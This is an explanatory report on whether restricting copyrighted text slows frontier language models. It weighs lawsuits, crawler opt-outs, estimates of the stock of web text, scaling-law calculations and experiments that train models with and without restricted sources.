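# Does restricting access to copyrighted text slow frontier AI when synthetic data can replace it?

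## What is being restricted, and what would count as slowing frontier models?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote, and copyright covers most of it. In recent years many of the owners have tried to stop AI developers from using their text, or at least to charge for it. Newspapers, novelists and academic publishers have sued developers, websites have blocked the programs that collect pages for training, and publishers have rewritten their terms of use. By June 2026 plaintiffs had filed more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies, most of them over copyright, according to Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026). Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright suits that month.

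Over the same period, developers have learned to train models partly on text that other models write. If that text is a good enough replacement for human writing, losing access to an archive does a developer little harm. Otherwise, the owners of human text hold something the most advanced AI companies need and cannot make themselves.

### How a model uses text

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), part of its defense against a group of authors who are suing the company, briefly describes, step by step, what happens to the collected text. Software first splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and turns each into a number. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average.

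The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives an excerpt, such as "drink red wine with", and gives a probability to each word that might follow, such as 35% for "chicken" and 20% for "beef". The training program compares these probabilities with the word that actually comes next and measures the error, called the loss. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (up to trillions of them) that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss, and repeats this process millions of times. Developers also test the model on text kept out of training, because a model that predicts unfamiliar passages well has learned general patterns and not just memorized its training text.

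A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. The later stages of training, called post-training, teach it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and, in newer models, reason through long problems and carry out tasks.

OpenAI says training requires hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of tokens. *A Game of Thrones*, one of the novels in the authors' suit, has 305,507 words, or roughly 400,000 tokens. Ten trillion tokens is therefore equivalent to about 25 million novels of that length.

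Developers want this much text because of scaling, the practice of improving models by increasing computing power, model size and training data together. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, traces the practice to university researchers, who took decades to find out that larger and more varied datasets made models better. According to OpenAI's lawyers, the company reached a similar conclusion after training GPT-1 and GPT-2 on self-published books and web text, and for GPT-3 it added books from Library Genesis, an online library of pirated copies. Data has to grow along with computing power and model size. A developer that multiplies its computing power without finding new text has to train the model on the same pages again, and the model eventually learns less from the repetition.

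### Lawsuits, blocks and licence terms

A lawsuit concerns copying that has already happened. The most closely watched one, *New York Times v. OpenAI*, is now before a single federal judge in Manhattan, along with about a dozen similar cases. The key issue there is whether training counts as fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Sulzberger, the newspaper's publisher, said in a 2026 speech, *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news*, that the suit had so far taken two and a half years and cost more than $20 million, which most news organisations could not afford. A suit can still change behaviour before any judgment, because a developer choosing text for its next model has to guess how the court will rule.

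Technical blocks restrict future copying. The most common is a robots.txt file, a text file in which a website's owner asks particular crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away. Crawlers can ignore the request. For a stronger block, the owner can set the server to refuse connections from a crawler's known addresses, or put articles behind a paywall. By the end of 2023, 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers, according to a Reuters Institute figure cited in PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, a trade-press account of the September 2026 court filings.

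These blocks don't stop all scraping. Sulzberger cites a study in which about 30% of scrapes by AI bots violated a site's explicit restrictions. Common Crawl, a non-profit that maintains a public index of billions of web pages, has captured paywalled articles because, as PPC Land reports, its crawler never runs the code that checks for a subscription. OpenAI has used that index since GPT-3. Blocks also can't remove text that was collected before they were in place. The *Times* adopted OpenAI's opt-out in August 2023, when GPT-4 was already on sale.

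The effect of a block also depends on which crawler it stops. OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to gather training text and others for retrieval, which means fetching current documents when a user asks a question. A newspaper that blocks only the retrieval crawlers makes ChatGPT worse at answering questions about recent news but doesn't change the underlying model. If it blocks only GPTBot, OpenAI doesn't train its next model on the newspaper's pages, but ChatGPT can still look them up.

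Licence terms restrict how a developer may use text that it can access. *The New York Times forbids the use of its work in training*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes terms of service that forbid using the newspaper's text to train AI systems without explicit permission. An older licence is now evidence in court, where the news publishers say that OpenAI obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million *Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, licensed only for non-commercial work on language. The *Times* has sued three AI companies and licensed its work to a fourth, so a refusal may start a negotiation over price.

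The text in dispute also varies. News archives are large and mostly old. The *Times* alone claims 6,030,928 articles, and OpenAI points out that two thirds of the *Times* articles at issue date from before 1981. The authors' suit covers only 212 books, most of them fiction. Academic publishers have gone to court over their journals and books. On forums, the people who write the posts generally own the copyright, while the company that runs the site controls access, so blocks and terms of use are more practical there than a copyright suit.

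Restricted text, meaning human-written text whose owner forbids or blocks its use for training, is a much smaller category than copyrighted text. Copyright applies automatically to almost anything a person writes, and most of those people have never objected to their writing being used for training.

### What a developer could use instead

Synthetic text, in the narrow sense, is pretraining text that a model writes. A developer might have a model turn an encyclopedia article into a dialogue between a teacher and a pupil, or write a textbook chapter from a list of topics, and then train another model on the result.

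The term "synthetic data" is also used more broadly to include a model's own attempts at a problem that have passed an automatic check. For example, a model writes a hundred versions of a computer program, and the developer runs each against a set of tests and keeps the ones that pass as training data. For mathematical proofs, a proof checker replaces the tests. The check adds information the model didn't already have about which attempts are right. Rewriting an encyclopedia article adds no such information; at best, it presents the same facts in a form that is easier for a model to learn from.

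Neither sort covers everything a newspaper prints. For example, nobody can write a test for whether the council voted last night to close the library, because finding out requires someone to be there or to ask.

### When a restriction slows anything

A limit is a binding constraint if tightening it lowers the result because nothing else can make up for it at similar cost. If a newspaper withdraws its reports on a national election, a model trained without them loses almost nothing, because rival papers, wire services and later histories cover the same events. But if the paper was the only one in a small town, the model loses much of the town's recent history, and more computing power can't recover it. The constraint also binds if a developer can replace the missing text only by spending ten times as much.

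A restriction could most obviously slow a developer by reducing the amount or quality of text available to train its next model, making that model weaker.

Copyright restrictions can also slow developers through expense and legal risk. Licence fees, lawyers and damages use up cash that could have bought chips, and fear of liability may lead a company to drop a dataset or delay a product. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors, the largest publicly reported figure of its kind. That is about 0.4% of the nearly $350 billion that, by Sulzberger's count, private investors put into American AI that year. But a single company had to pay it, and a smaller developer might not have been able to.

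A court could also force retraining by ordering a company to destroy a model it had trained unlawfully. The company would then have to repeat the work with text it was allowed to use. The *Times* asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models when it first sued, as the journalism magazine CJR reported in *The Times sued OpenAI. OpenAI says that isn't the whole story* (2024). The Berkeley law professor Pamela Samuelson, quoted in González Salmerón's *Can Copyright Survive AI?* (2025), sees in some of the suits "a desire to destroy these models". Some people see copyright litigation as a way to slow AI in general because of this remedy.

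Synthetic text might replace lost data and make a forced retraining quicker, but it does not reduce damages for books that a company downloaded years ago.

A restriction slows the frontier, meaning the best models that anyone has at a given time, only if it applies to every developer near the front or to a leader whom nobody else is close to matching. An order against OpenAI alone would hurt OpenAI, but its customers could move to Anthropic or Google the same week. OpenAI (2024) listed the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Israel as places whose laws permit training on copyrighted content (the EU's rules let owners opt out), so a ruling against developers in an American court would not settle what they may do elsewhere.

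A restriction could also lower quality in only one domain. A model might know less about local politics or recent fiction but write code as well as before. It would be less useful to people who care about local politics, and the owners of that text would have something to sell, but the frontier would not have slowed in any general sense. The natural measure of a general slowdown is how many months later the best available model reaches a given level of ability because of the restriction.

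### Impossible, essential or moot

The most quoted sentence in the dispute comes from OpenAI, which told a UK House of Lords committee that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted ...". The evidence, OpenAI's *Written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024), is dated 5 December 2023, and the *Telegraph* reported it on 7 January 2024, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI argues it is 'impossible' to train ChatGPT without copyrighted work*.

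OpenAI's sentence is a weaker claim than people usually take it to be. Its reason was that copyright covers virtually every sort of human expression, including forum posts and scraps of software code. The alternative it had in mind was training only on public-domain books and drawings more than a century old, which would be poor training data. But licensed text is copyrighted too, and OpenAI named licensed material as one of its three main sources, alongside the public internet and what users and human trainers provide. So the statement is compatible with developers paying for everything they use. It also concerned the leading models of 2023.

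The day after the *Telegraph*'s report, OpenAI published a reply to the *Times* lawsuit. It called any one sector, including news, a "tiny slice" of its training data, and said that no single source, including the *Times*, was significant for what its models learn. The two statements can both be true, because training could require copyrighted text as a whole without requiring any particular source. The news publishers claim about 10.8 million articles in total. At an assumed 1,000 words each, that is about 14 billion tokens, or 0.14% of a ten-trillion-token training run, though volume is only a rough guide to value. Both statements also suited OpenAI. A court has a reason to permit the copying if training needs copyrighted text as a whole. OpenAI also has a reason to pay little for any single source if none of them matters much on its own.

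Publishers answer that their share of the training data is worth far more than its size suggests. Sulzberger says that AI needs talent, computing power, energy and data, and that the companies pay for the first three. He says that five of the top ten sites used to train some of the most popular models belong to news publishers, and that the *Times* was the largest proprietary source in one major dataset. He also quotes a Microsoft vice president: "Premium content meaningfully improves response quality."

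This evidence is only suggestive. A site can rank near the top of a list of millions and still supply a tiny share of the text, and a remark about the quality of responses may reflect retrieval as much as training. His better argument is that original reporting adds new facts to the record, which AI products cannot do. That makes reporting as a whole hard to replace, but it doesn't show that losing any particular newspaper would matter to a developer, which is what the price of an archive depends on.

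The two sides disagree about whether licensing is practical. OpenAI argued in September 2026 that each work is an "infinitesimally small part of the whole", and that arranging a licence would cost vastly more than the work adds. Publishers' associations told the court that licensing is "practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable", in a brief that Albanese (2026) excerpts in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus Briefs*.

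On another view, synthetic data makes both claims moot. If models can write their own training text, then developers no longer need the text that publishers are restricting, and what OpenAI called impossible in 2023 is now merely inconvenient. The legal scholar Lee (2025) is more careful in *Synthetic Data and the Future of AI*, arguing that synthetic data can mitigate the copyright problem but not completely eliminate it. One difficulty for the stronger view is that the model producing the synthetic text was itself trained on human text, some of it restricted, and is often given a human document to rephrase. A developer that trains on the output may no longer depend on the archives, or may still depend on them indirectly.

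## How much human text is there, and how much of it can rights holders withhold?

The public web holds far more text than any developer has reported using. In *Will we run out of data?*, a 2024 paper from the research group Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate the stock of human-written public text worth training on at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They forecast that developers would be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing as they had. Text that rights holders withhold reduces this stock, so the effect of withholding it depends partly on how large the stock is.

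### From web pages to tokens

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) give the calculation in a longer paper of the same name, which they later rewrote. They estimate that Google's search index holds about 250 billion pages, with a range of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. An average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These central values give roughly 440 trillion tokens. When the researchers used the full range of each number instead, the median was 510 trillion.

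Much of that text isn't worth training on. From earlier filtering experiments, they estimated that a developer could use 10% to 40% of the deduplicated text without much loss of performance. Because a model can learn from the same page more than once, they then multiplied the amount of text by up to five to account for repetition. For example, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and reading each about three times gives roughly 300 trillion.

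The headline figure therefore counts the same pages several times. The distinct text behind it comes to somewhere between 50 and 200 trillion tokens.

The forecast also requires an assumption about how much text developers will use. The largest known training sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The researchers made one projection by extending that trend. Because computing power may not keep up with it, they made another based on the computing power they expected developers to have. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the most efficient use of a fixed amount of computing power. The most efficient run of C operations therefore uses about √(20C/6) tokens. The researchers expected runs of 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028, which would use about 400 trillion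 tokens, close to their projection of the whole stock by then. Giving both projections equal weight, they estimated a median year of 2028 for training sets to reach the size of the stock.

Developers often train on more text than this rule recommends, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. If they increase the ratio of tokens to parameters fivefold, the date moves earlier, to 2027.

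Adding all private text would delay the shortage of training text by only about a year and a half, since demand more than doubles every year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion tokens, and messaging apps about as much again. They doubt that anyone will use this text at scale, given the privacy and legal problems.

These figures are a forecast, and the group's previous forecast, made in 2022, was wrong. It predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can produce better models than collections of books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. Research also showed that repetition does less harm than previously thought, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. The estimate changed this much in two years and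 still has a tenfold range, so we can't use it to tell whether losing a few percent of the text will matter.

The training sets that developers have disclosed are well short of the limit. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented Swiss model, gives 15 trillion tokens, the same as Meta's Llama 3 in 2024. In a 2026 court filing, OpenAI said only "tens of trillions". If the old trend had continued, the largest training sets would now have nearly 60 trillion tokens. Leading developers rarely publish exact sizes, so one of them may have reached that size. Nearly 60 trillion tokens would be about a fifth of the central estimate of the stock, or the entire stock if the true amount of distinct text is near the bottom of its estimated range.

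### What opt-outs remove

Website owners began withholding text in large numbers in 2023. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains used in three public training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They used old copies of each site's robots.txt file to track restrictions month by month from 2016 to April 2024. The share of tokens in the three corpora that came from sites fully blocking an AI crawler rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5 to 7% by April 2024.

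The increase was much steeper among the sites that supply the most text. Among the 2,000 largest domains in each corpus, the restricted share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. For news sites in this group, it reached nearly 45%.

These figures overstate the restrictions any single developer faced, because Longpre and colleagues counted a site as restricted if it blocked even one of several organisations. Among the largest sites in C4, those that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of tokens, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. Owners block the crawlers they have heard of, so the best-known developer loses the most text and a little-known one may lose almost none.

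The text was also already in the corpora, so the 5 to 7% is what a developer would lose by deleting every page whose owner had since objected. The law may or may not require such deletion.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed every document whose site blocked AI crawlers in January 2025 from FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus filtered for educational quality, which shrank it by 8%. The developers of the Apertus language model applied robots.txt files from the same month to all their data from 2013 to 2024, and lost about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. The two 8% figures aren't independent, since both English collections derive from Common Crawl. The Apertus developers still had about 8.6 trillion tokens for a first stage of training that used 5 trillion.

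Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, which took away roughly another 4%. Together, the existing opt-outs and a large part of the news industry make up about 12% of a corpus chosen for its educational value.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that over 20% of the pre-2024 FineWeb-Edu tokens they sampled came from domains that now block Common Crawl. But they sampled only from the million most visited sites, and popular sites block more often, so their higher figure doesn't contradict the 8%.

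More recent surveys count websites, not tokens. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular sites. Of the 6,368 whose robots.txt file it could read, 17.8% blocked Common Crawl and 16.8% blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. Only 6.7% blocked the crawler behind ChatGPT's search. AnswerIndex first reported 25.2% for GPTBot, but lowered the figure when it stopped counting sites that refuse to serve their robots.txt file as blocking crawlers. Under the internet standard, a crawler may treat such a site as having no restrictions.

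News sites block far more. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites were blocking at least one training crawler in January 2026, compared with 58% (61 of 106) in February 2024. Smaller publishers block less. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, found in its survey *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that half of about 500 publishers block no AI crawler.

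Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets with a high rating for factual accuracy blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with a low rating. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports a similar gap, with 60.0% of reputable news sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites blocking at least one AI crawler. An 8% loss may therefore matter more than its size suggests, because the missing pages are better than average. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no general decline in Common Crawl's educational quality. The share of FineWeb, a cleaned version of the crawl, that scored as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards, but over roughly the same period, text from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26% of FineWeb.

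Blocks are also getting broader, as some large publishers that used to name the crawlers they didn't want now refuse every bot they haven't approved. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that Dow Jones, the *Journal*'s publisher, has disallowed all bots by default since May 2026, apart from an approved list of more than 60. The list includes three of OpenAI's bots, because OpenAI has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publisher sites now refuse bots by default. On these sites, the block also covers crawlers the publisher doesn't know about, and developers with a licence get text that their competitors do not.

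A common opt-out signal would have a similar effect. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a proposal for a single robots.txt entry that refuses all AI training, according to *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The companies gave different dates for starting to honour it. If using the entry becomes as easy as ticking a box in website software, the restricted share could grow well beyond the sites that have written rules so far.

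Terms of service restrict much more text. Longpre and colleagues found that 45 to 55% of the tokens in the three corpora came from sites whose terms restrict crawling or the use of their content in AI. Crawlers mostly ignore these terms, which are written for people and often contradict the same site's robots.txt file. If courts made developers obey them, the restricted share would be about half instead of 8%.

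### What a cut does to predicted performance

The 6,030,928 articles in the *Times* suit would total about 6 billion tokens if they average 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) each. That is 0.04% of a 15-trillion-token training run such as Apertus's, or 0.035% of a 17-trillion-token run. At the same average length, all 10.8 million works that the news plaintiffs assert would make up 0.07% of the 15-trillion-token run. The number used in training may be lower. According to PPC Land, OpenAI says the plaintiffs' own experts place only 6.3 million of the works in its training data.

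A developer can give a good source extra weight by training on it several times. The Apertus team used its highest-rated code twice in the last stage of training. But even five passes through the *Times* archive would make up only 0.2% of the run.

Scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, give a rough idea of what a larger cut would do. The best known comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who used it to design a model called Chinchilla:

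L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the size of the larger Apertus model, the second term is 0.0835, the third is 0.0840, and the predicted loss is 1.8575. Removing 8% of the text raises the third term to 0.0860 and the loss by about 0.1%, to 1.8595. On average, the model would give the correct next token a probability about 0.2% lower, for example about 49.9% instead of 50%.

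The table shows the same calculation for other cuts, assuming that the developer puts nothing in place of the missing text.

| Text removed | Share of 15 trillion tokens | Predicted loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.8575 | |
| *Times* archive | 0.04% | 1.8575 | 0.00001 |
| All works asserted by the news plaintiffs | 0.07% | 1.8575 | 0.00002 |
| Opt-outs as of January 2025 | 8% | 1.8595 | 0.0020 |
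| Opt-outs plus 1,158 news publishers | 12% | 1.8605 | 0.0031 |
| Half of all text | 50% | 1.8755 | 0.0180 |

A developer could easily make up for the missing 8% of text. By the same formula, a model with 7% more parameters, trained on the remaining text, would have the same predicted loss as the original. It would take about the same computing power to train and slightly more to run. Better training methods save far more text than opt-outs remove. In a test on a 3-billion-parameter model, the Apertus team's improved training recipe matched the final loss of a well-tuned standard recipe with 30 to 40% fewer tokens.

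If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, losing 8% of the stock of human text would make developers run out about five weeks sooner, and losing half would make them run out nine or ten months sooner. Progress would continue after that, because developers can keep enlarging their models while training on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the gains from doing so could match those from up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before leveling off.

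The formula behind these numbers treats all tokens as interchangeable, so the numbers would be right if opt-outs removed a random 8% of the web. But opt-outs fall mostly on news, science and health, and on the outlets with the best records for accuracy. Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted the formula to models with at most about 16 billion parameters, so applying it to 70 billion is an extrapolation.

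The formula also doesn't account for how rare a piece of information is. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, and most of that text is common words in predictable places. If a medical publisher withdraws the only good description of a rare drug interaction, the average hardly changes, because the passage was a few hundred tokens among trillions. But a doctor who asks the model about that interaction may get a wrong answer. Experiments that remove particular sources and then test the model on particular subjects therefore provide better evidence.

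### How blocked text reaches developers anyway

Removing a publisher's website from a corpus doesn't remove all its articles. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared an identical run of 50 words or word-pieces with pages from the *Times* website. Before they applied the opt-outs, 0.354% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu had such a match, and afterwards 0.267% still did. They read some of the remaining matches and found that many were *Times* articles republished by other sites. For Medical Xpress, a health news site that itself republishes other people's text, the share fell only from 0.702% to 0.637%. A publisher that blocks crawlers from its own website can't control the copies on other sites, whose robots.txt files may allow all crawling.

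Old crawls are a larger gap, because Common Crawl obeys a site's robots.txt file when it collects a page but doesn't delete earlier pages when the file changes. Its archive begins in 2008, and few owners objected to AI training before 2023, so a developer that uses the archive unfiltered gets 15 years of pages from sites that now refuse. Blocking therefore affects new writing much more than old. A newspaper that blocked every crawler in 2024 can keep its 2026 reporting out of the archive but not its reporting from 2016.

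Publishers now direct much of their anger at Common Crawl itself. Filtered versions of its archive supplied over 80% of the training text for GPT-3 and for Meta's first Llama model, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, and it has captured articles from behind paywalls. In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' association, demanded that Common Crawl stop enabling the unauthorised use of its members' work, PPC Land reports. The news plaintiffs in the OpenAI case say they never authorised the copies, and point out that Common Crawl tells users in its own terms to respect the terms of the sites it collects from. Site owners now block Common Crawl's crawler more often than any other in both the AnswerIndex and the IPTC surveys.

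Some crawlers ignore robots.txt. Deck notes that Perplexity, an AI search company, has used disguised crawlers to get around it, although Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies which found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Developers can also buy text from outside scraping companies. Owners make mistakes too, and Tobitt reports that the head of the advertising industry's technical standards body told a London conference that publishers' files contained "a lot of typos". Some publishers now refuse connections outright. When the magazine publisher People Inc. started doing this by default, the number of bots it blocked rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000, according to Deck.

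Blocked text could also enter training data through a chatbot's users. If a site blocks GPTBot but allows the crawler that fetches pages for ChatGPT users, its articles may appear in conversations, and a developer that trains on those conversations would also train on the articles. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti raise this possibility but don't claim to have observed it.

Some evidence suggests that paywalled books have reached training sets too. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested OpenAI's models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher founded by co-author Tim O'Reilly. OpenAI had no licence for the books. Each book has a free preview, and the rest is behind a paywall.

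The researchers split the books into 13,962 paragraphs and had another company's model write three paraphrases of each. They then showed an OpenAI model all four versions, in every possible order, and asked it to choose the original. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. A good model might do better even if it wasn't trained on the book, because it might be able to tell human prose from a machine's paraphrase. To allow for this, the researchers compared the model's results on books published before its training data ended with those on later books, which should not have been in that data.

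GPT-4o scored 0.82 on the paywalled text, where 0.5 is chance. This means that for a random pair of one earlier and one later book, there is an 82% chance that GPT-4o was better at recognising the earlier one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, scored 0.54, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini scored 0.56.

The evidence is suggestive but thin. The GPT-4o result rests on 24 books, and its confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. Two of the later books contained material that the model might have seen. GPT-4o Mini has the same cut-off date as GPT-4o but recognised almost nothing, perhaps because a small model memorises less or because it had different training data. Rosenblat and colleagues call their results preliminary. They also found all the books in Library Genesis, the pirate library from which OpenAI took books for GPT-3, so the text may have come from pirated copies, which a paywall can't block,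 rather than from the publisher's website.

Because of all these routes, blocking a site removes less text from a model's training data than the site's share of the web would suggest. A story that dozens of sites have republished is almost impossible to withhold. The exception is text that nobody has copied, such as articles in a specialist newsletter with 300 subscribers, which the publisher can probably withhold.

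### The Internet Archive

To try to close these routes, publishers have begun to block the Internet Archive, the non-profit digital library behind the Wayback Machine, which holds more than a trillion saved web pages going back to 1996. Lahiri's *Why news publishers are blocking AI from accessing internet archives* reports that 241 news sites block at least one of the Archive's four crawlers. Most belong to USA Today Co., the largest newspaper publisher in the United States. In June 2026, Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* cited a newer count of more than 340 American local news sites that limit the Archive's access.

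A *Times* spokesperson, quoted by Lahiri, said that AI companies were violating copyright law by using the newspaper's content on the Archive to compete with the newspaper. Known training sets include material from the Archive, and its saved pages are convenient for developers because they come with dates and sources. Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, calls the Archive "collateral damage" in a dispute between publishers and AI companies. The Archive has limited some bulk downloads and automated extraction in response. *The Guardian* restricted the Archive's access without cutting it off completely.

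The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compares the blocks to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies. News sites edit and delete articles, sometimes without saying so, and the Archive's copy may be the only record of what an article originally said. Wikipedia links to more than 2.6 million news articles in the Archive. EFF argues that copying pages for a searchable archive is well-established fair use, whatever the courts decide about AI training, and that publishers are damaging the historical record over a dispute the Archive didn't start. EFF is not neutral, since it also thinks there is a strong case that training itself is fair use.

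EFF's objection doesn't fully answer the publishers' complaint, since a library that lets anyone download its newspapers in bulk can also supply an AI developer. But the blocks do little to stop developers. They don't remove the pages that the Archive saved earlier, and the largest AI companies run their own crawlers and have years of stored text. The blocks mainly hurt people who need a public record of the web, including those who study AI training. Longpre and colleagues used the Wayback Machine to find when websites began refusing AI crawlers. Fan and colleagues did the same, but had to leave *The Guardian* out of their timeline because they could not get its old robots.txt files from the Archive.

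## What do models lose when restricted text is left out?

The most direct way to measure the loss is to train the same model twice, with and without the restricted text, and compare the results. Fan and colleagues did this for websites that had opted out by January 2025. They call the difference in performance the data compliance gap, and they found almost no gap on tests of general knowledge. Other researchers have left out much more text, and some of their models had larger losses in performance.

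### Training with and without the opted-out sites

Fan and colleagues trained three models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. The first model's data came from the whole corpus. For the second, they removed sites that had opted out, and for the third, they also removed the 1,158 news publishers. They kept everything else the same.

They then gave each model ten standard tests, mostly multiple-choice questions on school science, common sense and general knowledge. The model trained on all the text averaged 42.5%, the one trained without opted-out sites 42.8%, and the one trained without news publishers 42.6%.

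The 0.3-point gain from leaving text out is almost certainly chance. It comes entirely from WinoGrande, a test with two answer choices per question, on which the compliant model scored 57.5% and the non-compliant one 52.2%. On the other nine tests, the non-compliant model was ahead by about 0.3 points on average, which is also too little to mean anything with only one training run of each kind.

Some of these tests could hardly have detected a loss. All three models scored between 20% and 21% on CommonsenseQA, about what they would get by guessing among its five answer choices, so removing text could not have lowered their scores much.

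Pinocchio, a more detailed test of factual knowledge, did show losses. The compliant model was worse at recalling facts usually found in tables, lists or databases, and at rejecting false claims written to fool a language model. Fan and colleagues reported these losses only in a chart. They suggest that the missing tables came from scientific and medical sites, which often block crawlers, and that newspaper articles help a model reject false claims.

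The researchers expected removing news to hurt scores most on questions about political claims and facts that change over time, but scores on both held up. They attribute this to republished copies on other sites and overlapping coverage of the same facts.

All three models were trained on the same amount of text, drawn from a corpus of more than a trillion tokens, so the compliant models were trained on other pages in place of the missing ones. The experiment therefore measures the effect of changing the mix of text, whereas the scaling formula estimates the effect of having less text overall.

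### Adding the restricted text late in training

Training from scratch measures the gap exactly, but repeating it for every kind of text takes a lot of compute. Fan and colleagues also used an approximate method that takes less. They continued pretraining a model that had been trained only on compliant text, using either more compliant text or a mixture that included restricted text. During this final stretch, they gradually lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model. A developer that buys a licence when its model is nearly finished would be in a similar position.

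The experiment continued training two models, one already trained on 90 billion tokens for another 10 billion, and one already trained on 1.6 trillion for another 100 billion. The restricted text came from the 50 opted-out sites that had lost the most documents. Nine medical sites, including WebMD and the journals of the American Medical Association, supplied about 10 billion tokens. Ten news sites supplied about 1 billion, and six math and science sites supplied about 1.4 billion.

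Only the medical text made a noticeable difference. In the model trained for longer, adding it raised the score on PubMedQA, a set of questions from biomedical research, from 61.4% to 63.0%. The score on Pinocchio's questions about public health and science rose from 44.5% to 46.9%. When news was added, the score on a test based on Reuters articles fell from 65.1% to 64.6% and the score on questions about changing facts rose from 52.8% to 54.1%, but Fan and colleagues treat differences of that size as noise.

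The medical gain might also be partly noise. Adding mathematics and science text raised the health and science score to 45.6%, a gain almost half as large as the one from the medical text. In the model with less training, the medical text lowered the PubMedQA score from 57.4% to 57.0%.

But the researchers added very little restricted text. They mixed it in at its natural frequency with 4.5 trillion tokens of compliant text, so the medical sites made up about 0.2% of the final stretch of training, or some 200 million tokens. If such a small amount really adds two points, medical publishers' text is worth paying for. The news sites supplied only a tenth as much, perhaps 20,000 articles, so this was a weak test of whether news helps.

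### Books and newspapers in Norwegian

The Norwegian government commissioned a larger removal experiment after publishers' organisations asked for compensation. The National Library of Norway has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers, and the rights holders agreed to let researchers train models on them. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compares 7-billion-parameter models trained on two collections of text. The smaller collection had 40 billion words and no books or newspapers controlled by publishers. The larger had 82 billion words, including 18 billion from publisher-controlled books and 9 billion from publisher-controlled newspapers.

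Each model trained on roughly 260 billion tokens, about three passes through the smaller collection or two through the larger. The model trained on the larger collection scored 6.7% higher overall across 28 Norwegian tasks, which ranged from summarising news to correcting grammar.

The researchers also took the model trained on the smaller collection and gave it further training on one kind of text at a time. Newspapers raised its overall score by 6.4% and nonfiction books raised it by 3.2%, while fiction lowered it by 1.4%. Newspapers helped most with Norwegian grammar, punctuation and idioms, where the score rose by 52%, though reading comprehension got slightly worse.

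These numbers probably overstate what the restricted text contributed. The researchers also added about 15 billion words of other material to the larger collection, mainly web pages, code and encyclopedia text, to keep the balance of languages the same. And they compared the model that got extra training on newspapers with one that got no extra training. Extra training can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same amount on fiction made the model worse.

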